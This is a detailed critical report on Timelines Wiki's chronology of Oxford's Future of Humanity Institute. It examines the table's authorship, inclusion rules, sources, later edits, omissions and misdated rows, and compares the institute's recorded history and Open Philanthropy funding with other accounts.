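# The Timelines Wiki chronology of the Future of Humanity Institute

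## What the timeline is and how it was made

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. Its researchers worked on large questions about humanity's future, especially existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential. In its closing statement, the institute also said it had helped start AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), AI governance and effective altruism, along with work on the ethics of human enhancement, forecasting and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a simple landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced the institute's website on its last day.

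Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* is a chronology of the institute in a table of 166 rows, running from Bostrom's birth in March 1973 to the institute's closure. Each row gives one dated event with a category, a subject and a description. The page has changed a good deal since 2018, and this report describes the version stored on 11 April 2026. The wiki hosts similar chronologies on subjects as varied as nickel, vitamin D and the Cato Institute.

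### Who wrote it and who paid

Issa Rice wrote the first version of the chronology. Rice also runs AI Watch, a website that tracks people and organisations in AI safety. An online bibliography lists the chronology as Rice (2018), *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, dated 2 February 2018.

Vipul Naik provides most of the wiki's funding. He compiles a public database of donations and also publishes his own payments. *Contract work (all tasks) for Vipul Naik* lists 947 tasks from 2015 to March 2024, with the worker, payer, date and sum for each. New timelines are the largest item, at $51,848 of the $118,191.63 total. Naik also paid Rice $20 a month for several years to host and maintain the site.

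The FHI page has its own entry, dated 18 March 2018. Alex Flint paid Rice $300 for a completed version of 150 rows and 91,994 bytes, although Naik financed the wiki as a whole. This was a fairly big job for the site. Two months later, by comparison, Naik paid Rice $100 for a timeline of OpenAI with 37 rows.

According to the same record, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had a collaboration with FHI, paid Rice a total of $593.85 in July and August 2019 for help with FHI's recruitment. That work began sixteen months after the paid version of the timeline, so it is no reason to distrust the 2018 text. The last task in the record is dated 27 March 2024, three weeks before FHI closed, so the record doesn't show who was paid for later edits.

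### The page from top to bottom

The page opens with three sample questions for readers who arrive without a clear purpose: what FHI did in its first ten years, which websites it has been connected with, and who its early researchers were. The instruction for the second and third is to sort the table by its "Event type" column, which is now called "Category".

A short table called "Big picture" follows and divides the history into periods. The ethics of human enhancement is more prominent in 2005–2011 than later. The second period, 2011–2015, has more on existential risk and advanced AI, and ends with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary of that period, FHI seems to have published no annual reports then, so it is hard to tell what the institute regarded as its main achievements. The last period is 2021–2024. The table has no entry for 2016–2020, although 49 of the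 timeline's 166 rows fall in those years.

The inclusion criteria set out which events the editors mean to list. They differ by category, which matters to anyone counting rows.

| Category | What the editors mean to include |
|---|---|
| Publication | Only the "most notable": usually works that FHI featured or that outside sources discussed |
| Staff | All research fellows and leadership positions |
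| Workshop, Conference | All events FHI organised or hosted, but none that its staff only attended or helped to organise |
| Internal review | All annual review documents |
| External review | All reviews that seem substantive, "judged by intuition"; press articles only if they treat FHI or Bostrom at length |
| Financial | All substantial donations ("say, over $10,000"), including aggregated donations and those of unknown size |
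| Website | All websites associated with FHI |
| Social media | All new accounts with a known date, and question-and-answer sessions on Reddit |
| Nick Bostrom | Enough for a rough overview of his development before FHI |
| Project announcement, Initiative | Major initiatives and research programmes |
| Collaboration | Significant work with other institutions, including cases where FHI "played a major role in advising" |

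The timeline excludes all policy advice by FHI staff. The editors' stated reason is that staff gave such advice often and there was no easy way to pick out the most important occasions.

The timeline does not always follow these rules. A 2019 row records advice that FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute, gave to a United Nations panel. The rule on policy advice would exclude it, but it is listed under "Collaboration", which allows for a major advisory role. The rule on events is applied just as loosely. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 has a row, although another organisation ran it and FHI's connection is that Bostrom spoke there. The 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning also has a row, in its own category, "Conference Participation". Some large grants that FHI received have no row, so "all" describes an aim.

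After the main table comes a section of counts and charts. It includes the number of Google Scholar results that mention the institute by name, as of 14 December 2021: 16 for the year 2006, 50 for 2010, 139 for 2015 and 496 for 2020. (Naik's record lists a payment to Sebastian Sanchez at the end of that month for adding such tables to 52 timelines, at about $4 each. The entry does not name the timelines, but the dates are consistent with this one being among them.) A mention can be as little as an author's affiliation, so the counts measure FHI's visibility rather than its output. For 2017 there are 230 mentions and 17 rows in the main table; for 2020, the year with the most mentions, there are 496 mentions and one row. It is more likely that nobody was filling in the table as thoroughly as Rice had in 2018 than that FHI had nearly stopped working.

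The page ends with informal notes on what is still missing. Rice could find no "Achievements Report" later than the one that ends in 2010, though someone had promised a new one. Other open questions are what came of a research agenda called "Applied epistemology", when FHI took up work based on machine learning, and whether that was after it hired the researcher Owain Evans. None of the items concerns FHI's last five years. A plan for future updates refers editors to the news pages and quarterly reports on FHI's website, which FHI took down when it closed.

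### The sources and what they can date

Each kind of source in the reference list can fix some dates and not others.

Most of the timeline's coverage of the early years comes from FHI's own reports, which Rice read in archived copies. In 2006 the institute published a progress report every two or three months, and longer reports on its achievements followed. These are good evidence that a workshop took place or that a researcher arrived, but a report covering several years may date an event only to that period, so the table lists several workshops as "in" 2008–2010.

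Domain registration records are precise to the second. Somebody registered simulation-argument.com, a site for Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, at 08:55:28 UTC on 31 October 2001. But the record only shows when the name was bought, and a website may appear much later or never. Rice therefore usually added the first snapshot in the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. The snapshot gives the latest possible date for the site's appearance. The gap between the two dates is five weeks for simulation-argument.com and more than thirteen months for future-studies.com, another of Bostrom's sites. When a row relies only on a snapshot, the date shows little more than when the archive's software visited. The row for the Winter Intelligence Conference site, for example, is dated 15 August 2012, although FHI had held the first such conference in January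 2011.

For staff, Rice relied on CVs, LinkedIn profiles and archived staff lists. A profile gives the starting month that the person remembers or chooses to state. A staff list is weaker evidence of when someone joined. Carl Frey and Vincent Müller are listed as joining in 2013, but the source is a staff page archived on 15 June that year, which shows only that they were there by then. The exact dates of several books come from bookshop pages, which give the date of the edition on sale, not necessarily the first.

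Much of the "External review" category consists of forum posts, which have reliable timestamps. Most come from LessWrong, a group blog on rationality whose users argued repeatedly between 2011 and 2014 about whether FHI could make good use of more money. These posts are excellent evidence of what outsiders were discussing on a given day, but their claims about FHI are only as accurate as the poster's information.

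### What the selection favours

Sources like these shape the whole table, as the wiki's editors acknowledge. Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines* states that, unless a page notes otherwise, its events are not guaranteed to be a representative sample. Writers mostly follow what that page calls a "read some, follow references, repeat" procedure, so events that are easy to find and have definite dates are included more often. The editors run no formal test for the resulting bias. They say that a timeline usually cannot show accurately, for example, whether an organisation did more in 2010–2013 or in 2014–2017, although readers would like to use a table of dated events for such comparisons.

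The exception is a category that somebody has listed exhaustively. If the list of FHI's websites is complete, one can count websites. One cannot count publications, because the editors chose them for notability. The same page describes a paradox that follows from this. An organisation with a handful of papers may see all of them listed, while one with thousands may see none, because the writer has no means of picking out the important ones. Comparing the FHI table with another institute's table, row for row, would therefore be a mistake. (The editors do add, reasonably, that a person with a timeline is probably still better off than a person relying on memory.)

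The choice of rows is also deliberately slanted. Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* says that a good timeline should have rows that its subject would never include about itself. It recommends small "firsts" such as the registration of a website or the start of a mailing list, the content of discussions on blogs, and background events such as competitors' activities. The FHI table has many such rows, including the creation of FHI's Wikipedia article on 17 December 2006, the creation of its YouTube account in March 2009, and a 2011 LessWrong post that compares FHI's output with that of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group.

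FHI's own account is its Final Report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024). Anders Sandberg offers it as something like an oral history by some of the members, and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He had worked at FHI since 2006 and could explain why things happened, which a table of dates seldom does. The report and the timeline are not fully independent, because a large share of the timeline's early rows rely on reports that FHI wrote about its own achievements.

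### Layers of writing

References on the wiki usually carry an access date, the day on which an editor consulted the source. By far the largest group of dates runs from 7 February to 18 March 2018, the roughly six weeks in which Rice gathered the evidence on the institute's first thirteen years for the first version. A handful of references go back to the summer of 2017. The charts date from February 2021 and the Google Scholar counts from that December. Nearly every reference to an event in the institute's last six years, after 20 February 2018, has an access date of 13 or 22 September 2024, when the institute had already closed. A few references dated 15 December 2024 concern James Martin, whose gift to Oxford paid for FHI's start, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun as an FHI programme.

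The seams show. The text still calls Bostrom FHI's "first (and so far only) director", and describes Sandberg's post "as of March 2018".

Later editing added rows at the end and also changed existing ones. The wiki keeps earlier revisions of its pages, and two from March 2018 can be compared with the current text. In December 2016 FHI held a workshop on AI safety and blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. In March 2018 the timeline's row on the workshop listed some of the attendees, quoted FHI's description of the topic, and ended with a caveat that it was unclear whether any output had resulted. The current row lists the same attendees and paraphrases the description, but it omits the caveat and lists no output. The row on FHI's collaboration with the AI company DeepMind still notes, in slightly different words, that the collaboration's starting date is unknown.

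Elsewhere, the newer text adds praise. In March 2018, the Timelines Wiki row on the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* had only the title and the words "is published". The current row also says that the book became an influential text at FHI and in wider academic circles. That may well be true, but the row cites the same two references as before, a bookshop page and FHI's own list of books, and neither is evidence of influence.

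In March 2018, the row on *Superintelligence* said that MIRI had contributed substantially to the book's publication, and quoted Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, calling the book FHI's "most significant output so far". A general description of the book's subject has since replaced both statements. The row still cites the source for MIRI's contribution, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, though it no longer supports any particular claim there.

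Whole rows are missing too. Two papers on the March 2018 list, one by Stuart Armstrong and one co-written by Owain Evans, are not in the present table, and the totals suggest that other rows are also missing. Rice's paid version had 150 rows. The present table has 138 for events up to 20 February 2018, and at least two of those rely only on sources that an editor consulted in December 2024, which suggests they were added later. If the payment record counted rows in the same way, about 14 of the original rows are missing.

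The page credits Rice with the initial version and names no one for the later work. Naik, signing as Vipul, was still reviewing other timelines in 2024. In July he reviewed one in connection with an expansion and a payment (Vipul (2024), in *Talk:Timeline of Our World in Data*). On 8 December, a week before the last cluster of access dates, he reviewed the MIRI chronology after work by an editor called "Hith" (Vipul (2024), in *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Neither review covers the FHI page, and attributing its newer text to Hith would be a guess.

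## The founding and first decade, 2005–2014

### The founding date

Timelines Wiki dates FHI's founding to June 2005, when the Oxford Martin School (then the James Martin 21st Century School) was founded. The date is certainly right for the School. Garner (2005), in *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*, reported on 4 June that James Martin had endowed it that week and was in Oxford for the launch. But Garner does not mention FHI, and neither does *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, an early July article from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, that Times Higher Education (2005) also carried. According to the article, the School would have a small hub surrounded by research institutes, most of them with three years' funding. FHI is not among the three institutes it gives as examples. That proves little, since FHI may have had its money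 by then without being an obvious example.

The first firm traces of FHI date from autumn 2005. The timeline's references include an FHI web page that the Internet Archive saved on 13 October. Ten days later, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *The Philosophy of the Future* (2005), said that Bostrom "directs" the institute. An undated FHI holding page, probably from the same summer or autumn, describes the institute as "newly established", names Bostrom as director and promises job advertisements soon. FHI's first achievements report counts the institute's work from November 2005, and Sandberg took up his post the following January.

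FHI had a name and a director by 13 October 2005, and its research seems to have started in November. The School may have approved the institute in June, but the reports from that summer don't show this. Sandberg's Final Report and the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* give only the year, and the evidence doesn't support a more precise founding date than 2005.

The timeline has no row on how Bostrom won the School's support. In Ough's account, Bostrom learned through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher with an interest in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. (There is also a story that he sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner, but Ough treats it as institute lore.)

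### The first researchers

For the staff of the first decade, the table is more exact than the Final Report, which rarely says when anyone arrived.

| Researcher | Joined | Left | Subject, according to the timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders Sandberg | January 2006 | – | – |
| Rebecca Roache | 2006 | – | Ethics of human enhancement and new technology |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | December 2006 | October 2008 | Decisions under risk and uncertainty |
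| Nicholas Shackel | December 2006 | – | Theoretical ethics |
| Eric Mandelbaum | June 2010 | July 2011 | Cognitive science and philosophy |
| Stuart Armstrong | September 2011 | – | AI alignment, forecasting, decision theory |
| Daniel Dewey | 2012 | – | AI safety and machine ethics |
| Carl Frey, Vincent Müller | 2013 | – | Technology and existential risk |
| Nick Beckstead | June 2013 | November 2014 | Long-term priorities, existential risk |

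Four researchers arrived in 2006, but Sandberg writes that FHI in its early years had "only 3 salaried research staff aside from the director", and Ough also writes that Bostrom hired three. They may be describing the period after Hillerbrand left, when three remained if the others stayed on. Or FHI may not have paid all four. FHI shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and Sandberg writes that for a long time it grew up "inside and alongside" the centre, so some people may have belonged to both. For example, the timeline describes Guy Kahane as FHI's in two rows on books but has no staff row for him.

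The table records arrivals but gives leaving dates for only three of these ten people, so it does not show how many researchers FHI employed in a given year. It lists no arrivals between December 2006 and June 2010, which fits Sandberg's account of an institute short of money. FHI was also not entirely free to choose its staff. Sandberg recalls that outside members of the faculty sat on the appointment panels, so some candidates had to be people whose work those panels would understand.

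The strangest omission from the timeline's staff rows is Toby Ord. The timeline is meant to list every research fellow, and by the end of 2014 five of its rows name Ord as an author or collaborator, including one that calls him an FHI researcher. Ough counts him among the senior staff, along with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who has no staff row either. Readers who sort the table to find the early researchers, as the page advises, will miss both.

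Müller's date is probably too late, because Sandberg places him at an FHI research seminar in May 2012 and links his hiring to a programme that began in 2011. Armstrong's and Dewey's dates match the Final Report, in which Sandberg describes both as technical AI safety researchers. They are the first people in the table whose main subject is AI.

### From human enhancement to AI

FHI began with a broader focus than AI. Its holding page lists four starting programmes. Two concern human enhancement, the use of science and technology to improve people's minds, bodies or lifespans beyond the normal. A third covers global catastrophic risks. The fourth contains the only mention of AI, which is listed with molecular manufacturing as an example of a radical technology.

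EU funding reinforced this emphasis. FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 and studied the ethics and social effects of enhancement, with the Oxford team working on cognitive enhancement. The table's entries for the project are a website in March 2006 and two workshops. The best-known paper on the subject from these years is Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (July 2006). Bostrom and Ord ask people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence whether it would also be bad to lower it. Those who say yes need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If they can't, the likely cause of their view is a bias towards the status quo.

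The institute also studied risk from the start, at first mainly as a problem of method. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (December 2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is poor evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, since nobody could observe the alternative. They avoided this problem by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would be on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the disasters are rare.

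*Probing the Improbable* (2009), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, is about calculations that yield a tiny probability of disaster. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument behind the calculation is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety study usually estimates only P(X|A). If this is one in a billion but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the second term may be far larger than the first, making the estimate a poor guide to the real risk. They applied this reasoning to the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the planet and, in Sandberg's summary, found the earlier safety analysis somewhat flawed.

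Two other projects from this period were attempts to start a field. On 26 and 27 May 2007, FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in such detail that a computer could run a working copy of it. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap set out what neuroscience and computing would need to achieve first. According to the timeline, the roadmap became a foundational guide for later research on AI alignment. Sandberg says more modestly that whole brain emulation "has remained a small and somewhat specialized field", though a growing one.

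*Global Catastrophic Risks* (September 2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, covered asteroid impacts, nuclear war, nanotechnology and other large dangers as a single subject. The Final Report treats it as one of the main achievements of the early years.

Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books, according to Sandberg. The table lists three publications for those months. Sandberg admits that FHI produced some of this work to satisfy grant requirements.

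The institute's focus shifted from cognitive enhancement to catastrophic risks and AI around 2010. Sandberg explains that the enhancement work was coming to an end and that its likely effect on the world now looked small by comparison. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it took over the book. The timeline's entries support this account, as the last book on enhancement, *Enhancing Human Capacities*, appeared in March 2011, two months after the first Winter Intelligence Conference.

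That conference, on 14–17 January 2011, was FHI's first explicitly focused on AI, and Sandberg dates the institute's turn towards AI to it. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke there, and FHI circulated an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. The timeline has the dates right but mentions neither fact, and it describes the conference like one more interdisciplinary meeting. FHI held the second in December 2012, alongside a research conference on artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's. It included two days on the impacts and risks of such systems.

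In September 2011, Bostrom became director of a sister programme on the impacts of future technology. Its most famous result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (September 2013), which estimated that 47% of American jobs might be taken over by computers. Sandberg calls the figure widely cited and misunderstood.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. In it, he argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could become powerful enough to shape the future according to its own goals, and that by default those goals would not include human welfare. People would therefore have to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one.

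The book is the first publication row devoted to the dangers of AI, but the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* shows the work that led up to it. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) describes how to design an AI so that it has nothing to gain by resisting a change to its goals. It has an FHI report number from the year before Armstrong's staff row. Sandberg and Bostrom produced a survey on machine intelligence in 2011. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build AI first and are tempted to skimp on safety. Armstrong also wrote on "oracle" AI, which would only answer questions. None of these has a row. Their omission is consistent with the editors' promise to include only the most notable publications, but the table does include a 2012 report from the same series on how many backup copies something needs to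 survive indefinitely.

By the end of the decade, the School described FHI quite differently. Its ten-year report, *Ideas into Action*, introduces the institute by describing AI and biotechnology as technologies that could transform the human condition or endanger civilisation. The report's two pages on FHI do not mention human enhancement.

### What the table adds

Sandberg organises the Final Report around ideas and leaves out much of the institute's ordinary life. The timeline's table includes some of it, with a row for each of FHI's early progress reports. Three issues appeared in 2006, but the fourth took another six months, and by then FHI had apparently dropped "Bimonthly" from the title. In the first issue, Bostrom wrote "we pursue an opportunistic research agenda", which Sandberg quoted in 2024 as a statement of how FHI chose its questions.

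Robin Hanson, an economist and later an FHI research associate, started the blog Overcoming Bias on 20 November 2006. An early list of its 21 contributors includes Bostrom, three of the four researchers who joined FHI that year, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Sandberg counts the blog as part of FHI's outreach, while the timeline records only that Hanson started it with what "seems" to have been FHI's support.

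In February 2009 the forum LessWrong grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias. Sandberg calls the blog LessWrong's seed but says no more about the connection. According to the timeline, FHI sponsored LessWrong but contributed little to the site directly.

The timeline has separate rows for LessWrong discussions of FHI's funding, including one from June 2011 and a 2013 comparison of four charities for donors, in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, answered questions. When Sandberg explains in the Final Report why FHI's early research was so scattered, he quotes a commenter from the June 2011 discussion who wrote that the lack of unrestricted money forced FHI to chase academic grants for less relevant work.

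The timeline misclassifies *The Future of Humanity Institute Could Make Use of Your Money*, a September 2014 LessWrong post, as an external review. Its author, Daniel Dewey, had joined FHI two years earlier, according to the timeline itself.

### Missing events and wrong dates

The timeline's worst omission from the first decade is the Global Catastrophic Risks conference of 17–20 July 2008. The timeline is meant to include every event FHI hosted, but it has no row for this one. Sandberg calls the conference an important milestone in building an academic community around the subject, and even the Alignment Forum's very short entry, *Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)*, names it among FHI's main activities. The timeline does have a row, dated to the day, for the January 2008 registration of global-catastrophic-risks.com, the site where FHI later posted photographs, videos and press coverage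 of the conference.

The table also omits an informal survey and a workshop from that week. The LessWrong post *Link dump future of humanity institute technical reports* summarises the reports on both. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the results of the survey, in which participants guessed the chances of various disasters before 2100. Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) covers the workshop, a day of discussion that FHI and an Oxford programme on policy foresight held on 21 July.

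The second large conference without a row in the timeline is Philosophy and Theory of AI, which FHI hosted in Oxford in September 2013. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. The omission matters for understanding FHI's change of subject, because the conference brought philosophers and computer scientists together on AI a year before *Superintelligence*. The timeline does include the smaller workshop that FHI hosted two months later for MIRI's mathematicians.

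Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, a book about reasoning from evidence that one could only have because one exists to observe it, has the date 21 June 2010. The source is a bookshop page for a reissue. According to the European Forum Alpbach's *Nick Bostrom*, Routledge published the book in 2002 and again in 2010, and Bostrom's own *Media resources and contact information* gives 2002. The mistake is worse than eight years suggests, because it reverses the order of events. *Anthropic Bias* came out three years before FHI existed, and the 2005 doomsday paper relies on the same kind of reasoning. In the table, the book looks like a product of the institute's first five years. (Sandberg makes a milder slip of this kind. His text dates *Global Catastrophic Risks* to 2008, but his footnotes give 2011, the year of its reissue.)

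The row for 1 January 2009 is out of date. Bostrom posted a proposal on Overcoming Bias that day for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. He suggested that they imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true, let the delegates bargain and vote, and act on the result. He said he was writing a paper on the idea with Ord. In March 2018, the Timelines Wiki row described that paper as apparently unpublished, which was fair at the time. The current row still does so "as of 2018", although FHI issued *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* as a technical report in 2021. That report is by Newberry and Ord, so Bostrom's paper with Ord may never have come out, but the row doesn't show that FHI published anything on the idea beyond a blog post.

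## Open Philanthropy's grants and FHI's other income

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was by far FHI's largest funder. The Timelines Wiki table lists two of its grants: $115,652 in September 2016 for Piers Millett's work on biosecurity, and $1,995,425 in March 2017 for general support. Open Philanthropy's own database lists eight.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | In the timeline? |
|---|---|---|---|
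| September 2016 | $115,652 | Hiring Millett to work on biosecurity and pandemics | Yes |
| March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support | Yes |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 | Work on global catastrophic risks | No |
| February 2020 | $939,263 | New doctoral places | No |
| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme | No |
| 2021 | $3,121,861 | Programmes for early-career researchers, over two years | No |
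| August 2021 | $30,000 | A survey of economists | No |
| August 2021 or later | $400,000 | Administration and operations | No |

(The last date is an inference. The database seems to run from newest to oldest, and the grant for administration comes first.)

The timeline includes two of Open Philanthropy's eight grants, which account for $2,111,077 of the $20,439,235 total, or about 10%. The July 2018 grant alone makes up 60% of the total. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* also gives a total of over $20 million as of July 2022.

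### The two grants that the timeline records

Open Philanthropy thought of these two as parts of one grant. According to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017), the larger part came later for logistical reasons. Open Philanthropy makes the case for both in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

At that time FHI received about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants, which arrive irregularly. Its unrestricted reserves were about £327,000. FHI planned to add £1 million of the new grant (£1,620,452) to those reserves and spend the rest on junior staff. With reserves covering more than a year's costs, it could offer somebody a job before knowing whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between grants. FHI had lacked such flexible funding in its early years.

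Beckstead, the former FHI researcher, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. The assessment is favourable but expresses doubt about how much good more money would do. A large share of FHI's most important work seemed to come from Bostrom, who already had funding and gave junior researchers little guidance, so doubling the budget might produce much less than twice the results.

The timeline's row on the 2017 grant has become less accurate with editing. In March 2018 the row had only the words "for general support". According to the current text, the grant was meant to expand FHI's research capabilities "in existential risk and policy recommendations", but most of the money was for reserves, and Open Philanthropy counted policy analysis among FHI's weaker areas.

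The older row was also more precise about who paid. It used the verb "recommends" and explained that the recommendation went to Open Philanthropy's own fund, to the foundation Good Ventures or to some other entity. The current row has "grants" instead, although the row for 2016 keeps "recommends". This is an easy slip, and even Good Ventures writes that Open Philanthropy "awarded" the 2017 grant. But Good Ventures publishes its own list of many of the same grants, so anyone adding up FHI's income who treated the two lists as two donors would count that money twice.

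### The 2018 award

The July 2018 award is the timeline's most serious financial omission. It was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The School named Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as joint donors, while the Future of Humanity Institute named only Open Philanthropy in its announcement.

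The money was for work on AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's term for studying how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects. The largest portions were for a training programme under the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance. It would also pay for up to eight graduate students.

Sources give different figures for the award, mainly because some report the maximum FHI could receive and others the amount the funder had committed so far. The October 2018 announcements give "up to £13.3 million", with £6 million up front and the rest dependent on hiring. By September 2019, the exact maximum was £13,328,434 over three years, and the funder had committed $12,066,809.93 of it, according to Good Ventures.

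Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, which the funder last revised in January 2021, gives later figures. By then the ceiling had risen by £100,000 to £13,428,434, and the commitment had reached $12,250,810. The database entry uses only the dollar figure.

Open Philanthropy committed $12,250,810 of an award of up to £13.3 million. It converted three of its other grants to FHI at between $1.22 and $1.30 to the pound. At those rates, the committed sum is roughly £9.4–10.0 million, or 70–75% of the maximum. In the Final Report, Sandberg describes the award as a grant of £13.3 million, without "up to".

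He adds that a large part of it remained unspent, which he blames on the Faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and its later hiring freezes, but he gives no figure. Since he starts from £13.3 million, the unspent part may include the £3–4 million that the funder apparently never committed, so we can't tell from his account how much money FHI received but didn't use. The commitment grew by only $184,000 between September 2019 and January 2021. Such slow growth would make sense if FHI was hiring few people, though much of the increase may just reflect the higher ceiling.

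### Later grants and money that went elsewhere

Open Philanthropy continued to fund FHI after 2018, mostly to train young researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* covers the doctoral places (Oxford calls its PhD a DPhil). Three months later, Open Philanthropy made two grants totaling £1,298,023 for hiring future scholars, described in its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. In both cases, a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

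The same committee handled the 2021 funding of $3,121,861 for early-career researchers, which went through the University, according to Open Philanthropy. This is a little surprising, because Sandberg writes that the Faculty froze FHI's fundraising from 2020. The freeze must have had exceptions or taken effect more gradually than he implies.

The grant for the economist survey was much smaller. According to Open Philanthropy, the survey asked economists how likely global growth was to increase significantly. The grant's date comes from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. Open Philanthropy sent the $400,000 for administration through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a different route from the 2021 training grant.

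The $20.4 million total leaves out some money that benefited FHI, because the funder filed it under other recipients. In December 2022, Effective Ventures received £1.5 million ($1,835,390) for an Oxford office that FHI shared with several other organisations, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*. Open Philanthropy also recommended $776,271 to the University and the Centre for Effective Altruism for a new office that FHI would share. The two sums come to $2,611,661, but nobody has published FHI's share, so the total should not include them.

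FHI also had its own charity, which the timeline doesn't mention. The Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* shows that the foundation, whose purposes included supporting FHI, registered on 23 November 2020 with Bostrom as chair and Beckstead among the other trustees. In the year to March 2022 it had an income of £270,350 and spent £72,820, though the register entry doesn't show how much of that reached the institute. The founders had incorporated the charity by 25 March 2020, but Sandberg doesn't give the month in which the fundraising freeze began, so it's unclear whether they created it to get around the freeze.

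The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor, had given FHI nearly $250,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. The timeline has no row for this funding either.

### Income before Open Philanthropy

The best figures for the earlier years are in a footnote to Sandberg's Final Report. The timeline lists most of the same sources but not the amounts they paid.

| Source | Period | Sum in the Final Report | What the timeline has |
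|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, initial funding | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | FHI's founding, without a sum |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | The programme's launch, without a sum |
| A private donor to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | Nothing |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | The collaboration and a conference, without a sum |
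| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Three rows on donations, without sums |

Sandberg states that 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. His percentages are roughly right for these sources, whether or not the sums overlap. If all five sums are separate, they total £4.385 million, of which the School gave 57%, Amlin 20.5% and private donors 22.5%. If the £225,000 is already part of the £760,000, the total is £4.16 million and the shares are 60%, 22% and 18%, which are closer to his.

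Sandberg's split can't cover all of FHI's income, and probably covers only the core funding. It doesn't account for the EU money behind the ENHANCE project or the large research grants of 2015. Over the eleven years from 2006 to 2016, £4.385 million is about £400,000 a year, but Open Philanthropy found an income of about £1 million in early 2017. It listed the Future of Life Institute (an American non-profit that funds AI safety research), the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust as current funders.

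The timeline does best on two of those research grants. Its rows for 2015 record $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute to Bostrom for a new centre on AI strategy, and €2 million from the European Research Council. Sandberg gives $1.8 million for the Future of Life Institute, but he counts all FHI researchers together. A grant to Owain Evans, which the timeline mentions without giving its size, probably accounts for much of the difference.

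The timeline is less accurate about the purpose of the European grant. It lists AI safety and reducing existential risk, but Sandberg describes a project on uncertainty and precaution, which aimed to find a better guide than the precautionary principle for decisions under radical uncertainty.

The rows on private donors are hard to use even for counting gifts. One, for 2008–2009, records gifts from three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation. Another, for 2008–2010, records "about 10" donations from private individuals. The periods overlap, so some gifts may appear twice. The third row relies on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Thanks* (2014), a one-sentence note that thanks a donor called Investling Group but gives no amount.

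The largest sum in the table, $100 million, went to the Oxford Martin School rather than directly to FHI. In March 2009 James Martin pledged another $50 million to the School if other donors would match it, and they did. The timeline presents the total as a boost to institutes like FHI. By Sandberg's figures, FHI received £2.5 million from the School in all, including its initial funding.

### What a reader would conclude from the financial rows

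The timeline has eight rows in its "Financial" category, the last dated 29 September 2017. In that row, a grant scheme gave Gregory Lewis £15,000 to research biological risks with FHI. The timeline has no row for the July 2018 award, which was about 600 times as large.

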